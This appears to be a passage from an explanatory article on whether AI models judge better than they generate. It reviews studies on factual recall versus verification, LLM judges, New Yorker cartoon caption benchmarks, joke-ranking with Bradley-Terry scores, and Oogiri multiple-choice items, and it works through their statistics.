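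"The Generative AI Paradox" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 datasets of dialogue, reading, summaries and everyday reasoning. In the free-text version, the model wrote an answer and three paid online workers voted on whether it was acceptable. In the multiple-choice version, the model picked an answer from a list. For the human baseline, workers answered the same multiple-choice items and judged the human-written answers already in the datasets. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the two models did better than people at writing answers but worse at picking them, and on seven, both models did.

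In this baseline, different people wrote the reference answers and did the picking. Some of the reference answers also showed little effort. For a question about why Austin went to a bar after a rough day at work, the human answer was "Settle down", while the model wrote two long sentences about stress and relaxation. Workers who preferred GPT-4's answers often cited their length, elegance or extra information. People trying to impress a judge might have written better answers, so the human writing score is probably too low.

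The picking score depends heavily on the distractors. For summaries of news articles, GPT-4 picked the key 100% of the time when the distractors were summaries of other articles, so its writing score could not have exceeded its picking score. West and colleagues then made harder distractors by swapping up to two names in the source text and having GPT-4 write summaries of the altered version. GPT-4's accuracy fell to 19%, while people stayed accurate. Part of that fall may reflect style, because a person had written the key and GPT-4 had written the distractors.

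The image experiments used different systems to produce images and to pick between them. Midjourney drew images from descriptions. Versions of CLIP and OpenCLIP, which match images to text, were given two images and picked the one that better matched the text.

| Source of the descriptions (2023) | Midjourney draws a matching image | Best CLIP or OpenCLIP model picks the match | People pick the match |
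|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 85% | 88% | 93% |
| PaintSkill | 80% | 85% | 99% |
| T2ICompBench | 71% | 88% | 97% |
| DrawBench | 63% | 85% | 100% |

The picking models scored higher than Midjourney on every set, although guessing alone would earn them 50%. Midjourney also had an advantage, because it drew four images each time and passed if any of them matched. The case for the paradox here depends on the last column and on the assumption that ordinary people would draw worse than Midjourney, which West and colleagues considered impractical to test. Because different systems did the drawing and the picking, these results can't show whether the two abilities go together in one model.

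### What equal averages hide

Even when the same model both writes and picks answers, we can learn little from its two average scores about how the two skills are related. Suppose a model writes a good answer on 60 of 100 items and picks the key on 60 of the same 100. It could have succeeded on the same 60 items both times, or the two sets could share as few as 20.

| Result on an item | One shared ability | Two independent abilities |
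|---|---|---|
| Writes a good answer and picks the key | 60 | 36 |
| Writes a good answer, misses the key | 0 | 24 |
| Picks the key, writes no good answer | 0 | 24 |
| Fails at both | 40 | 16 |

If the successes are independent, the expected overlap is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, or about 36 items. In the shared case, if the model picked the key on an item, it will also write a good answer there. In the independent case, its chance of writing a good answer on such an item is 36/60 = 60%, the same as we would have estimated without the choice test.

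An overlap above 36 doesn't prove a shared ability either. Suppose half the items are easy, with a 90% chance of success at each job, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. Both averages are still 60%. If the two jobs have nothing else in common, the expected overlap is 50 × 0.81 + 50 × 0.09 = 45 items. The nine extra items come entirely from the mix of easy and hard items. A careful study therefore has to compare the jobs item by item and allow for differences in difficulty.

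### Producing and judging, item by item

In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models, including Llama 3.1 405B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large 2, on both answering questions and judging answers. Each model answered 100 questions from each of 21 tasks, then marked three weaker models' answers to the same questions as correct or incorrect. Lin and colleagues did not ask the models to choose between two answers, because that would have turned judging into another multiple-choice test.

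Models that answered more questions correctly were usually better judges too, but this could be simply because some models are better at everything. Lin and colleagues therefore recorded, for each question, whether the model answered correctly (*G*), whether it judged the other model's answer correctly (*J*) and whether that other answer was correct (*A*).

*A* matters because the judges were too generous. On average they marked between 11 and 22 percentage points more answers as correct than really were. A judge like that does well whenever the answer in front of it is right, which happens most often on easy questions, and those are the questions it can answer itself. The partial correlation removes this effect:

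*r*(*G*,*J* | *A*) = (*r*_GJ − *r*_GA · *r*_JA) / √((1 − *r*_GA²)(1 − *r*_JA²))

Each *r* on the right is an ordinary correlation between two of the three records. If *r*_GJ = 0.4, *r*_GA = 0.5 and *r*_JA = 0.6, the result is (0.4 − 0.3)/√(0.75 × 0.64), or about 0.14. Most of the apparent link between answering and judging would then come from the correctness of the judged answer.

Lin and colleagues report this figure for 33 combinations of model and dataset. It was below 0.3 in 25 and between 0.3 and 0.5 in the other eight. They conclude that judging is largely independent of answering. That conclusion is somewhat too strong, because two yes-or-no records can't correlate perfectly unless their success rates are equal. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly and judges 60% of answers correctly, the ordinary correlation can't exceed about 0.41, even if the model judges correctly only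 on questions it answers correctly. This limit matters most for the school mathematics problems, where several models answered nearly everything correctly.

More direct evidence comes from questions that the judge answered correctly and the weaker model got wrong. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only about 60% when judging these wrong answers. They often accepted a wrong answer even though they had answered the same question correctly themselves.

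Lin and colleagues found that showing each judge its own earlier answer as a reference raised the partial correlation between answering and judging by about 0.35 on average. Some of this increase is automatic, since a judge that compares everything with its own answer will tend to be right when that answer is right and wrong when it isn't. On MMLU-Pro, the reference improved judging only for models that answered more than half of the questions correctly.

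Published findings can seem to conflict because some compare models and others compare items. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) makes this distinction explicit, noting that better judges can also be better writers across a group of models, even if each model's verdicts often clash with its own output. A picking score might therefore help someone choose among ten models for a writing job but be of very little use for predicting which slogans any of them will write well.

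### Preferences over every candidate

Right-or-wrong records also don't show how strongly a model favours an answer. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) therefore compared the probability that the model writes each candidate answer with the probability that it says "yes" when asked if that answer is correct. They converted both to log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and measured the correlation between them.

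For Gemma-2-2B, a small model with about two billion parameters, the correlation was 0.76 on a test of categories, such as whether a bee is an insect. It was 0.55 among the correct pairs alone, so part of the 0.76 came from both methods separating correct pairs from incorrect ones. On trivia questions, where all the candidates were correct, it was 0.19. The model's most likely completion of "Olives are a kind of" was "fruit", but it answered "no" when asked whether olives are fruit.

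That is a plain contradiction, but a low correlation doesn't always indicate one. Gemma also agreed that a poodle is a mammal while giving "mammal" a fairly low probability as the next word after "A poodle is a kind of", which is reasonable because "dog" is a more natural way to finish the sentence. When it writes, a model has to divide probability among all the possible answers, but when it judges them, it can answer "yes" to any number of them. For example, it could approve of a hundred umbrella slogans and still have only a 1% chance of writing each one.

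Rodriguez and colleagues then trained small models so that the more likely they were to write an answer, the more likely they were to say "yes" to it. The correlation between the two rankings rose by about 0.32 on average. But closer agreement does not necessarily improve either task. On trivia, Gemma became much worse at writing answers, with its score for ranking correct answers near the top falling from 52.8 to 9.6 out of 100.

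### Facts that a model recognises but cannot recall

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, traced how the gap arises during training. They invented 150 facts so that the models could not have seen them before, for example that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on ten differently worded sentences per fact. At intervals during training, they asked each model to supply the answer, to confirm a correct one and to reject a wrong one.

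The models consistently learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. For a while, some verified facts well above chance but could produce almost none. When training shifted to unrelated facts, production collapsed while verification declined more slowly. When Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact's answer with a new one, the models wrote the new answer but still confirmed the old one as well. A multiple-choice item that offered the new answer and three unrelated distractors would not detect that the models still accepted the old answer.

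Large commercial models had a similar gap. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. When shown a score and asked if it was right, it accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time, an average of 84%. The 34-point difference overstates the gap, because guessing gets 50% on a yes-or-no question and almost nothing on a basketball score. If verification is rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfect accuracy is 1, it scores (0.84 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.68, which reduces the gap to 18 points.

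### Building and guessing in Minecraft

*GUESSBENCH* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, concludes that creating a build in Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks, is easier for Gemini 2.0 Flash than identifying one. The test uses a game within Minecraft in which one player builds something, such as a caterpillar, and the others guess what it is. Gemini correctly identified 40% of 100 builds by human players. When given the 100 answers instead and asked for an image of a Minecraft build of each, it succeeded 80% of the time.

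With 100 items per task, the margins of error are about 8 and 10 points, so chance can't explain the difference, but the scoring might. An image passed if it contained the right things and looked as if someone could have built it in Minecraft, a standard that many different images of a caterpillar would meet. A guess passed only if it gave the player's word, even though Zhu and colleagues found that some builds have several valid answers. Under the formal definition given earlier, the set of acceptable answers was very large for the image task and usually had one member for the guessing task.

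The material also differed, because the model had to interpret amateurs' hurried builds but could draw the most recognisable caterpillar it knew. Whoever checked its images had to know what each one was meant to show, which makes a vague shape much easier to accept. A fairer test would show the model's images to people who don't know the answers and count how many they identify under the rules the model faced. The model could also try to identify its own images in a fresh conversation.

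The guessing task also required the model to write its own answer rather than choose one, with help from a hint that gave the length of each word and about a quarter of the letters. On the full set of 500 builds, GPT-4o identified 57.8% with the hint and 22.6% from the image alone. The 80% and 40% therefore compare two kinds of production, drawing and naming, and neither figure measures how well the model would pick from a list.

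### Why checking is often easier, and when it isn't

When a model judges better than it produces, the usual explanation is that producing an answer requires a search and checking one doesn't. Solving a sudoku may take trying many numbers, but checking a finished one only requires looking at each row, column and box. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) extends this argument to creative work, where the writer has to search beyond familiar answers for something both good and new. It concludes that where no exact check exists, choosing with an approximate judge raises the expected quality of the result but can't guarantee a good one.

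West and colleagues found that GPT-4 was often better at checking sentences than at writing them when the rules were exact. One of their tasks asks for a ten-word sentence in which the third word is "soft", the seventh "beach" and the tenth "math". A model has to plan ahead to write such a sentence, but it only has to count words to check one.

Writing can be easier than judging when good answers are plentiful and the flaws are subtle. A writer can choose to produce a plain, accurate summary, but a judge has to assess whatever someone else wrote, including a summary with one name changed. Judging can also require knowledge that writing does not. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan to solve climate change, which nobody can evaluate without answering difficult economic questions. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) cites a case from software testing in which language models were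 better at writing rules for deciding whether a program's output is correct than at recognising which of these rules were right.

Novelty may be another exception. A writer can come up with a new slogan by luck, but a judge has to know existing slogans to confirm that it is new. In the search argument, the novelty requirement makes only the writer's task harder, which seems wrong for any judge who takes the requirement seriously.

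### Little evidence from creative work

Few of these experiments tested creative writing. Davidson and colleagues distinguish an aesthetic gap from the factual gap and from the computational gap found in puzzles and proofs. As an example of the aesthetic gap, they note that people can recognise the brilliance of Shakespeare's prose without being able to write it. But they measured only the factual gap, partly because aesthetic quality is hard to measure objectively. Lin and colleagues included 100 creative-writing tasks, on which the partial correlations ran from 0.12 to 0.46. But they scored a model's own answer as right or wrong, on a dataset of human preferences, so the correlations are little guide to how well it writes. A study of the Japanese joke game Oogiri, covered later, compares joke writing with joke rating more directly.

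*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) also has models both write and judge stories. The models in each family wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, such as one about the last phone call ever made. They also judged pairs of stories, seeing each pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for a position. Post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, made the models' stories more predictable but hardly shifted their judgements towards predictable stories. A test of judging alone would therefore have missed most of the change.

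Predictability differs from quality, so this doesn't establish whether the better judges wrote the better stories. To check whether the models could judge stories at all, the experiment also paired intact stories with ruined ones, such as the same words in random order. In a pilot, this check worked when the question was which story was "better", but failed when it was which was "more creative". Someone who had asked only which was "more creative" might have concluded that the models couldn't judge stories.

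## Cartoon captions: matching, ranking and writing jokes

Captions for *New Yorker* cartoons are among the few kinds of creative work that come with a record of what thousands of people thought of them. Each week the magazine prints a cartoon without a caption and invites readers to write one. Editors choose three finalists from the thousands of entries, and readers vote for the winner. In later contests, readers could also rate entries online as "unfunny", "somewhat funny" or "funny", and the average ratings rank all of a week's entries.

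In *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?*, Hessel, Marasović and colleagues (2022) built two kinds of multiple-choice item and one free-text task from 14 years of these contests, covering 704 cartoons. Some of the models they tested worked from the images. Others could process only text, so they received human-written descriptions of the cartoons.

### Matching, ranking and explaining

In the matching task, the model gets a cartoon and five captions and must pick the one written for that cartoon, so the chance level is 20%. The key is a finalist from that week's contest, and the distractors are finalists from other weeks. People wrote all five captions and editors or voters liked them all, so the model can't identify the key by its quality. Hessel and colleagues also balanced the items so that no caption was more likely to be a key than a distractor. When they trained T5-11B, a language model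 with 11 billion parameters, on the captions without the cartoons, its choices-only accuracy was 19.4%.

A model can still solve many of these items without any sense of humour. *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (Vural, Kukul and colleagues, 2026) includes one in which a giant amoeba occupies an airline seat. The correct caption is "I don't care if he's single-celled, he should have bought two seats", and one of the distractors is about a medical bill. Anyone who knows that an amoeba has one cell can pick the correct caption. Other items, such as one with a subtle reference to the primatologist Jane Goodall, require more knowledge, but even then the model only has to recognise the connection.

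The ranking task removes this shortcut, because both captions belong to the same cartoon. For a cartoon with absurdly large coffee mugs, the correct answer is "Can you please pass the cow?" and the distractor is "Welcome to Insomniacs Anonymous." Both fit the picture, so the model has to choose the funnier one, and the chance level is 50%. Each correct answer is either one of the editors' finalists or a caption that the editors passed over but the crowd rated highly. The distractor is drawn from the remaining entries, after a filter has removed obviously poor ones and near-duplicates.

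Without seeing any cartoons, the trained T5-11B picked the crowd's favourite caption 59.4% of the time and the editors' finalist 64.5% of the time. This is only partly a fault in the items, because a well-phrased line may simply be funnier, and earlier research on the contest had found that readability helps to predict which captions people prefer. But a model could learn to recognise neat phrasing and score well above chance without understanding the jokes.

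In the free-text task, the model explains why a caption is funny. One of the researchers wrote 651 explanations, about 60 words each, as if to a friend who hadn't got the joke. Crowd workers compared the model's explanation with the human one, without knowing which was which. A model passes if the workers show no preference for the human's. The task doesn't test whether the model can tell a good joke from a bad one, since every caption it explains is already a successful one.

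The results below are from models released between 2019 and 2023.

| Model or people | Matching | Ranking, crowd's key | Ranking, editors' key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| T5-11B, trained on captions alone | 19.4% | 59.4% | 64.5% |
| CLIP, trained on the task, using images | 62.3% | 57.0% | 66.9% |
| GPT-3, trained on the task, using descriptions | 75.1% | 64.8% | 69.8% |
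| GPT-4 (May 2023), shown five examples, using descriptions | 84.5% | 73.3% | 68.2% |
| Three people, using images | 94.0% | 83.7% | 64.6% |

People did better than every model at matching and at predicting the crowd's choices, but they did no better at predicting the editors' choices than T5-11B, which was not shown the cartoons. The human scores come from only three people (two of the researchers and an acquaintance of the project), who each tried 100 items per task, so GPT-3's five-point lead over them on the editors' choices could be luck. People's accuracy fell from 83.7% on the crowd's choices to 64.6% on the editors', which is too large a drop to be luck. The same model can therefore be better or worse than people at judging captions, depending on whose choices are used as the answer key.

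The crowd workers preferred the human's explanation to GPT-4's in 68% of 130 comparisons. GPT-4's clearest losses usually came from misreading the scene. In one cartoon, two cave people in a hole look at a man in a cave, and the caption is "Personally, I'm not a big fan of modern architecture." GPT-4 took the hole to be the modern architecture. Simple automatic scores can be poor measures of free-text quality. Workers preferred GPT-4's explanations to GPT-3's 93% of the time, but GPT-3 scored slightly higher (5.07 against 4.99) on BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference text.

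### Harder versions of the ranking task

Later teams took both captions in a pair from the crowd's ranking, which let them control how far apart the two were. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) paired a caption from the top ten with one ranked between 1,000th and 1,009th. Even the lower-ranked caption is fairly good, because a contest attracts more than 6,000 entries and 1,000th place is ahead of about five sixths of them. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo reached about 70% on caption pairs, where guessing would score 50%. Zhou and colleagues added a harder set, which paired captions ranked 30th to 39th with captions ranked 300th to 309th. In early 2025, OpenAI's o1 scored 58% on this set and GPT-4o scored 53.9%, with chance again at 50%.

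BIG-Bench Extra Hard is a collection of 23 reasoning tasks from Google DeepMind. Its caption task mixes one top-ten caption with nine ranked around 1,000th, which lowers the chance level to 10%. In the sample item, two people sit with wine in a restaurant, and one of them is wearing a suit of armour. The correct answer is "This is not what I expected when you said you were middle aged." The distractors include "Sorry. It's laundry day" and "So, do you like horses?", and a reader could easily prefer one of those.

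GPT-4o scored highest of the 12 models that Kazemi and colleagues tested in early 2025, with 23%. DeepSeek R1 scored 20% and o3-mini 16%. Guessing on 200 items usually gives a score between 6% and 14%, and eight of the 12 models fell in that range. The reasoning models had no advantage here, although they did far better than GPT-4o on counting and arithmetic.

The change of format, rather than worse judgement, could produce nearly all of the fall from 70% on pairs to 23% on ten-caption lists. Suppose a model is 7/3 times as likely to choose the top caption as any given weaker one. On a pair, it is then right with probability (7/3)/(7/3 + 1) = 70%. With nine weaker captions on the list, the same preference gives (7/3)/(7/3 + 9), or about 21%. The calculation assumes that the nine distractors are equally tempting and that the model's preferences don't shift when the list gets longer. GPT-4o's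 23% is well within the margin of error of that prediction, so both tasks may measure the same modest preference for the top caption.

Some of the errors may come from inaccurate descriptions of the cartoons rather than poor judgement of humour. The models in BIG-Bench Extra Hard read descriptions that GPT-4o had written for an earlier dataset. When Zhou and colleagues checked 379 descriptions, including some from that dataset, they found errors in 23.5% of the machine-written ones. A few were serious, such as GPT-4o's description of a turtle and a snake facing each other for a cartoon that shows two snakes, one of them halfway through swallowing an animal.

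### Whose taste the key records

Vural and colleagues gave four of these tests to a professional captionist with long experience of the contest. They also tested 21 graduate students from their own research group and a range of models, including OpenAI's o3.

| Test (April 2026) | Chance level | Expert | Students | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 20% | 100% | 53.0% | 83.3% |
| Ranking, finalist against non-finalist | 50% | 100% | 65.6% | 62.9% |
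| Top ten against about 1,000th | 50% | 60% | 54.7% | 69.1% |
| 30th to 39th against 300th to 309th | 50% | 40% | 52.3% | 54.6% |

According to Vural and colleagues, the expert's score fell from 100% to 40% because professionals look for originality and craft, while the crowd prefers jokes that are easy to get. If they are right, a low score on the last two tests can reflect good judgement, and beating the expert on them shows only that a model's taste is closer to the crowd's.

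The evidence for this reading is thin, partly because it is unclear how many items the expert answered. The user study had 15 questions per task, but Vural and colleagues also write that the expert completed the items from the automated evaluation, which had 300 to 385 per task. They give no separate count for the expert. Scores of 60% and 40% would fit 9 and 6 right answers out of 15. In that case the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/15) = 0.13 and the margin of error is about 25 points either way, so neither score differs reliably from chance. If the expert did answer all 350 pairs in each set, the margin shrinks to five points, and 40% would mean a real tendency to prefer the caption the crowd ranked lower.

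The two perfect scores are also hard to interpret. The expert belongs to the research team, and someone who has followed the contest for years may remember published finalists. In the ranking test, Hessel and colleagues also counted some captions as correct that only the crowd, not the editors, had favoured, so an expert who gets every item right has presumably agreed with the crowd on some of them.

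Zhou and colleagues had already tested five well-known figures from the caption contest on the same two kinds of pair, with 50 pairs of each kind, scored against the crowd's preferences. On average, the five agreed with the crowd on 78% of the easier pairs and 61.6% of the harder ones. Bob Mankoff, the former *New Yorker* cartoon editor who started the contest, did best, agreeing with the crowd on about 85% of the easier pairs. Two of the experts picked at random agreed with each other on 77% of the easier pairs, about as often as they agreed with the crowd. On the harder pairs, they agreed with each other more often than with the crowd, 68% of the time. This could reflect shared professional taste, but 50 pairs are too few to be sure.

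Editors and crowds therefore probably differ, but by much less than the contrast between 100% and 40% suggests. The better evidence is still the older result, in which the same three people matched the crowd far more often than they matched the editors.

The students' scores show how much a human baseline can depend on who takes the test. The students matched 53% of captions to the right cartoon, while the three people in the original study matched 94% on the same kind of item. The captions are full of American idiom and allusion, and the students' research group is based in Turkey, which may explain part of the gap. o3 scored below the original three people at matching, but it would have looked superhuman if Vural and colleagues had used only the students as their baseline.

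### Training a model on the crowd's votes

If the answer key records a particular audience's taste, a model should improve by learning about that audience. Zhou and colleagues tried two ways to teach GPT-4o about the people who rate captions. They first gave it personas, such as Mankoff or a lawyer in her fifties who has read the magazine all her life. On a sample of 200 pairs, GPT-4o scored 76.5% with the lawyer persona and 73.5% with no persona, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The Mankoff persona made no difference. On a larger set of test pairs, GPT-4o scored 67.3% with the best combination of persona, examples and explanations.

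The second way was fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task. They used the crowd's ranking to make 20 pairs of captions for each of 279 cartoons, and trained GPT-4o on the resulting 5,580 pairs. In tests on 100 other cartoons, its accuracy rose from 67.3% to 82.4% on the easier pairs and from 53.9% to 63.2% on the harder ones. The fine-tuned model scored slightly above the experts' average and slightly below the best expert on both sets.

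Zhou and colleagues present this as evidence that training can fit a model to particular groups and individuals, but they tested only the fit to a group. They used votes averaged over everyone who rated a caption, so the model learned the crowd's taste and may be no better at guessing what any one reader finds funny. Predicting the crowd's taste is useful for running a caption contest, but whether it counts as judgement depends on how far one trusts the crowd.

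The same experiments compared explaining jokes with choosing between them. Zhou and colleagues' humour expert found that o1-preview, an early reasoning model, explained captions well more than 85% of the time. Giving those explanations to GPT-4o before it chose raised its accuracy only from 73% to 76%, and giving it its own explanations lowered its accuracy to 71%. Zhou and colleagues call it paradoxical that models can explain a joke but not rank two of them. This is less surprising given that a person can explain a pun well while thinking it poor, and that the prompt introduced each caption as the winning one and asked why it was funny, so the model could find something to praise in both.

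Vural and colleagues also trained models for the task, but concentrated on the reasoning. They first trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that processes images, on podcasts, books and commentary about caption writing, and then on worked examples of identifying what is odd in the cartoon and explaining how the caption makes sense of it. Finally, they rewarded the models for choosing the correct answer, with extra reward when the reasoning behind a correct choice referred to the picture and showed attention to style.

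The largest version, with 72 billion parameters, improved from 55.6% to 76.1% on the finalist ranking, well above o3's 62.9%. It improved from 53.7% to 62.6% on top-ten captions against those ranked around 1,000th, but only from 50.3% to 50.9%, about chance, on the hardest pairs. The gains differ this much even though the finalist and hardest-pair tests both involve choosing the funnier of two captions. Some of the finalist gain may come from learning what finalists look like, and small differences in crowd rank may be too noisy for anyone to predict well. But the experts scored 61.6% on similar pairs, which suggests there is still something to learn.

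### From pairs of jokes to a ranking of writers

In all the tests described so far, models judge or explain jokes that people wrote. In 2026, SemEval, a yearly series of competitions in language processing, included a joke-writing task called MWAHAHA. Its English test set has 300 prompts, each with a news headline that the system has to write a joke about. The headlines give every system the same material and prevent a model from just reciting a joke it has memorised.

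This kind of task has no answer key, and asking a judge to score each joke out of ten works badly. *HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) found that model judges tended to give nearly every joke the same score. It therefore used pairwise comparison, in which a judge sees two jokes about the same headline and either picks the better one or calls a tie. With nine models, there are 36 possible pairs per headline, or 10,800 comparisons for the whole set. The remaining problem is how to combine these verdicts into one ranking.

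The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each competitor a positive number, its strength, and sets the chance that A beats B at

*P*(A beats B) = *a*/(*a* + *b*)

where *a* and *b* are the two strengths. If A is one and a half times as strong as B, it wins 1.5/2.5 = 60% of the time. Only ratios matter, so multiplying all the strengths by ten changes nothing.

Suppose three models write jokes about 100 headlines. A beats B on 60 of them, B beats C on 75, and A beats C on 70. The first two results imply that A is 1.5 times as strong as B and B is three times as strong as C. A should then be 4.5 times as strong as C and beat it 4.5/5.5 = 82% of the time, but it won only 70%. No set of strengths fits all three results exactly, so the usual method is to choose the strengths that make the observed results most likely. With these strengths, each model's expected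 number of wins equals its actual number, which is 130 for A, 115 for B and 55 for C. If C's strength is set to 1, the best fit is about 2.9 for A and 2.4 for B.

| Pair | Observed wins for the first | Wins predicted by the fitted strengths |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60 | 55 |
| B against C | 75 | 70 |
| A against C | 70 | 75 |

The ranking is A, B, C, and the fit has narrowed A's lead over B because A did worse than expected against C. Leaderboards usually report strengths on the Elo scale used in chess, where *a* = 10^(*R*/400) and *R* is the rating. A 70-point lead corresponds to winning about 60% of the time.

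The method takes little computation and handles missing comparisons, since a model that was never compared with C can still get a rating through its results against B. But it assumes that one number per model is enough. If A's puns beat B's satire, B's satire beats C's absurd stories, and those beat A's puns, the formula gives all three models the same strength, so the ratings don't show the pattern. Like any count of votes, a 60% win rate also doesn't show how strong the judges' preferences were. The strengths are relative, so the top model of nine may still not be funny.

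### How far to trust a model that judges jokes

Ajayi and Mitra used Llama 3.3 70B as the main judge and Qwen 2.5 72B as a second. Each judge had to state what made the winning joke work, such as wordplay or absurdity, and what was wrong with the losing one. They designed this format after simpler prompts led judges to prefer longer jokes, declare too many ties or favour jokes by models from their own family. They also swapped the order of the jokes to offset position bias.

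The two judges ranked the nine models in nearly the same order, with a Kendall's tau of 0.889. Tau is the number of pairs of models that both judges put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. The judges agreed on 34 of the 36 pairs and disagreed on two, which gives (34 − 2)/36. This is good evidence that the ranking is replicable, but not that it is right, because two language models trained on similar text may misjudge jokes in the same way.

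Model judges need to be compared with people. Ajayi and Mitra report that on hard pairs, in which both jokes were funny, agreement between people and model judges tracked agreement among people. This is the right standard for a matter of taste, but it can be a low one. If two people agree on only 60% of such pairs, a judge can match human agreement and still disagree with a person on 40% of them. This may be good enough for ranking models, because random errors on single jokes partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, though a constant bias towards one style doesn't.

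The choice of contestants raises further doubts. Llama 3.3 70B was both the main judge and one of the nine writers. Two smaller Qwen models also competed, so each judge rated jokes from its own family. Strong bias is unlikely because the judges agreed closely, and each would have had to favour the other's family as well. Ajayi and Mitra also entered HumorGen-7B, a small model they had trained for humour, and they conclude that specialised models can match far larger ones. That comparison is worth repeating with human judges and a different team.

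### Are the best pickers the best joke writers?

None of these studies can show whether models that are better at choosing captions are also better at writing jokes, because none measured the same group of models on both tasks. The contest benchmarks rank models by how well they choose captions, and HumorRank ranks them by what they write. Of HumorRank's nine contestants, which include GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Haiku, only the small Qwen 2.5 7B also appears in the BIG-Bench Extra Hard results, and one model is too few to measure a correlation. It scored 13% there, which is within the range of guessing.

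The nearest thing to a test comes from Vural and colleagues, who also asked the model they had trained to pick captions to write them. For a cartoon of a fairy with a plunger hovering over a bed, the model before training wrote a line about "bedtime maintenance" to keep dreams flowing. After training it wrote "Sorry, I can't grant wishes—just unclog drains." The second is shorter and sounds more like something a cartoon character would say. But they print only a few examples and didn't have people rate the captions, so they may have chosen good ones.

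A model that is better at picking captions could also help another model write them, even if it can't write good ones itself. Zhou and colleagues suggest using their fine-tuned model to select the best of many machine-written captions. That model was 82.4% accurate when the captions were ranked about a thousand places apart, but only 63.2% accurate when they were closer. Captions that one model writes for one cartoon may well be closer still in quality, in which case the picker would add little. A direct test would have about ten models both choose between captions and write their own for the same new cartoons, with readers rating the results. Studies of Oogiri, a Japanese joke game, come closer to this design.

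## Oogiri, a Japanese joke game, as choice items and as a writing task

Oogiri is a Japanese comedy game in which players think up funny replies to a prompt. The prompt can be a line of text, a picture, or a picture with words to complete. *Oogiri-Master* (Murakami, Kamigaito and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the prompt asks for the worst commit message ever (a commit message is the note a programmer attaches to a code change), and the reply is "It works on my machine."

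The game is popular on Japanese television and online, where players vote for the replies they like. The result is a large stock of short jokes, with votes that roughly show how much people enjoyed each one. Researchers have used these jokes as options in choice items and have also had models write new replies to the prompts, whereas most of the cartoon caption tests only had models choose.

*A Causality-aware Paradigm for Evaluating Creativity of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) uses the Oogiri-GO collection, which the same team introduced in December 2023. The collection has 134,148 replies, about 61,500 in Japanese, 48,800 in Chinese and 23,800 in English. Two thirds of the replies respond to a picture. They come from Bokete, a Japanese oogiri website, and from social networks such as Twitter and Weibo. About 78% have a like count. The team kept 5%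 of the replies for testing and used the rest for training.

The likes are an imperfect record of taste. Murakami and colleagues point out that Bokete shows voters how popular each reply already is, which encourages them to vote for the popular ones. Oogiri-GO also averages only about eight replies per prompt, so the most-liked reply may be the best of a weak set rather than a good joke.

### The choice items, distractor by distractor

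Huang and colleagues made four kinds of choice item by adding one option at a time. Each kind's name gives the number of options before the T and the number of correct options after it.

A 2T1 item pairs a human joke, the correct answer, with one distractor, a literal description of the picture by the captioning program BLIP2. A 3T1 item adds something unrelated to the prompt, such as the caption of another picture. A 4T1 item also includes a rewrite of the joke by the language model Qwen-14B. A 5T2 item adds another human joke, and the model being tested has to find both human jokes. Five options form ten possible pairs, only one of which is right, so the chance level is 10%.

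These are the results for picture prompts, from models of 2023 and 2024:

| Item | Chance level | GPT-4V | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3T1 | 33% | 29.1% | 22.6% | 19.2% | 20.5% |
| 4T1 | 25% | 15.1% | 18.6% | 18.6% | 16.6% |
| 5T2 | 10% | 3.9% | 11.9% | 10.6% | 6.6% |

The team tested the 2T1 items only on models that work mainly in English. On picture prompts, four such models scored between 15.8% and 37.6%, below the 50% expected by chance.

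### Why the scores fall below chance

Most of these scores are worse than random guessing. Bad luck is unlikely to explain this, because the test set should hold roughly 4,500 replies to pictures, and with that many items a guesser's score on 3T1 would stay within about 1.4 points of 33%. Something in the items or the scoring must have led the models towards wrong answers.

The models may have preferred literal descriptions. InstructBLIP, an open model that processes images, scored 19.8% on the 2T1 picture items. If it named an option every time, it chose the dull caption over the joke in about 80% of cases, so it could tell the two apart very well. Developers train such models to describe pictures accurately, as the caption does. It is impossible to tell from the score whether a model that picks the caption lacks a sense of humour or has misunderstood the task.

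Unreadable answers may also explain some low scores. Otter, a small open model, scored 3.8% on 2T1 items with text prompts. It may have chosen the distractor 96% of the time, or it may often have failed to name an option, which a strict scorer would count as wrong.

The machine rewrite probably lowered the stronger models' scores the most. On English text prompts, GPT-4 scored 49.2% with three options, well above chance, and 20.4% when the rewrite was added as a fourth. If the rewrite took choices from the other options in proportion to their popularity, GPT-4 chose it about 59% of the time (1 − 20.4/49.2). Choosing the rewrite isn't clearly a mistake, because it keeps the idea of the joke and may be easier to follow. Unless readers find it less funny than the original, the answer key only shows which of the two a person wrote.

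The rewrite should also have made the items easier for a shrewd test-taker. In the old TruthfulQA, a test-taker could reject two options with the same meaning, but in a 4T1 item one of those two must be the joke, so guessing between them would score 50%. On 5T2 items, rejecting the caption and the unrelated reply leaves three options and three possible pairs, so guessing would score 33%. GPT-4V scored 3.9%, so it either didn't use this method or kept choosing pairs that included the rewrite, which are always wrong.

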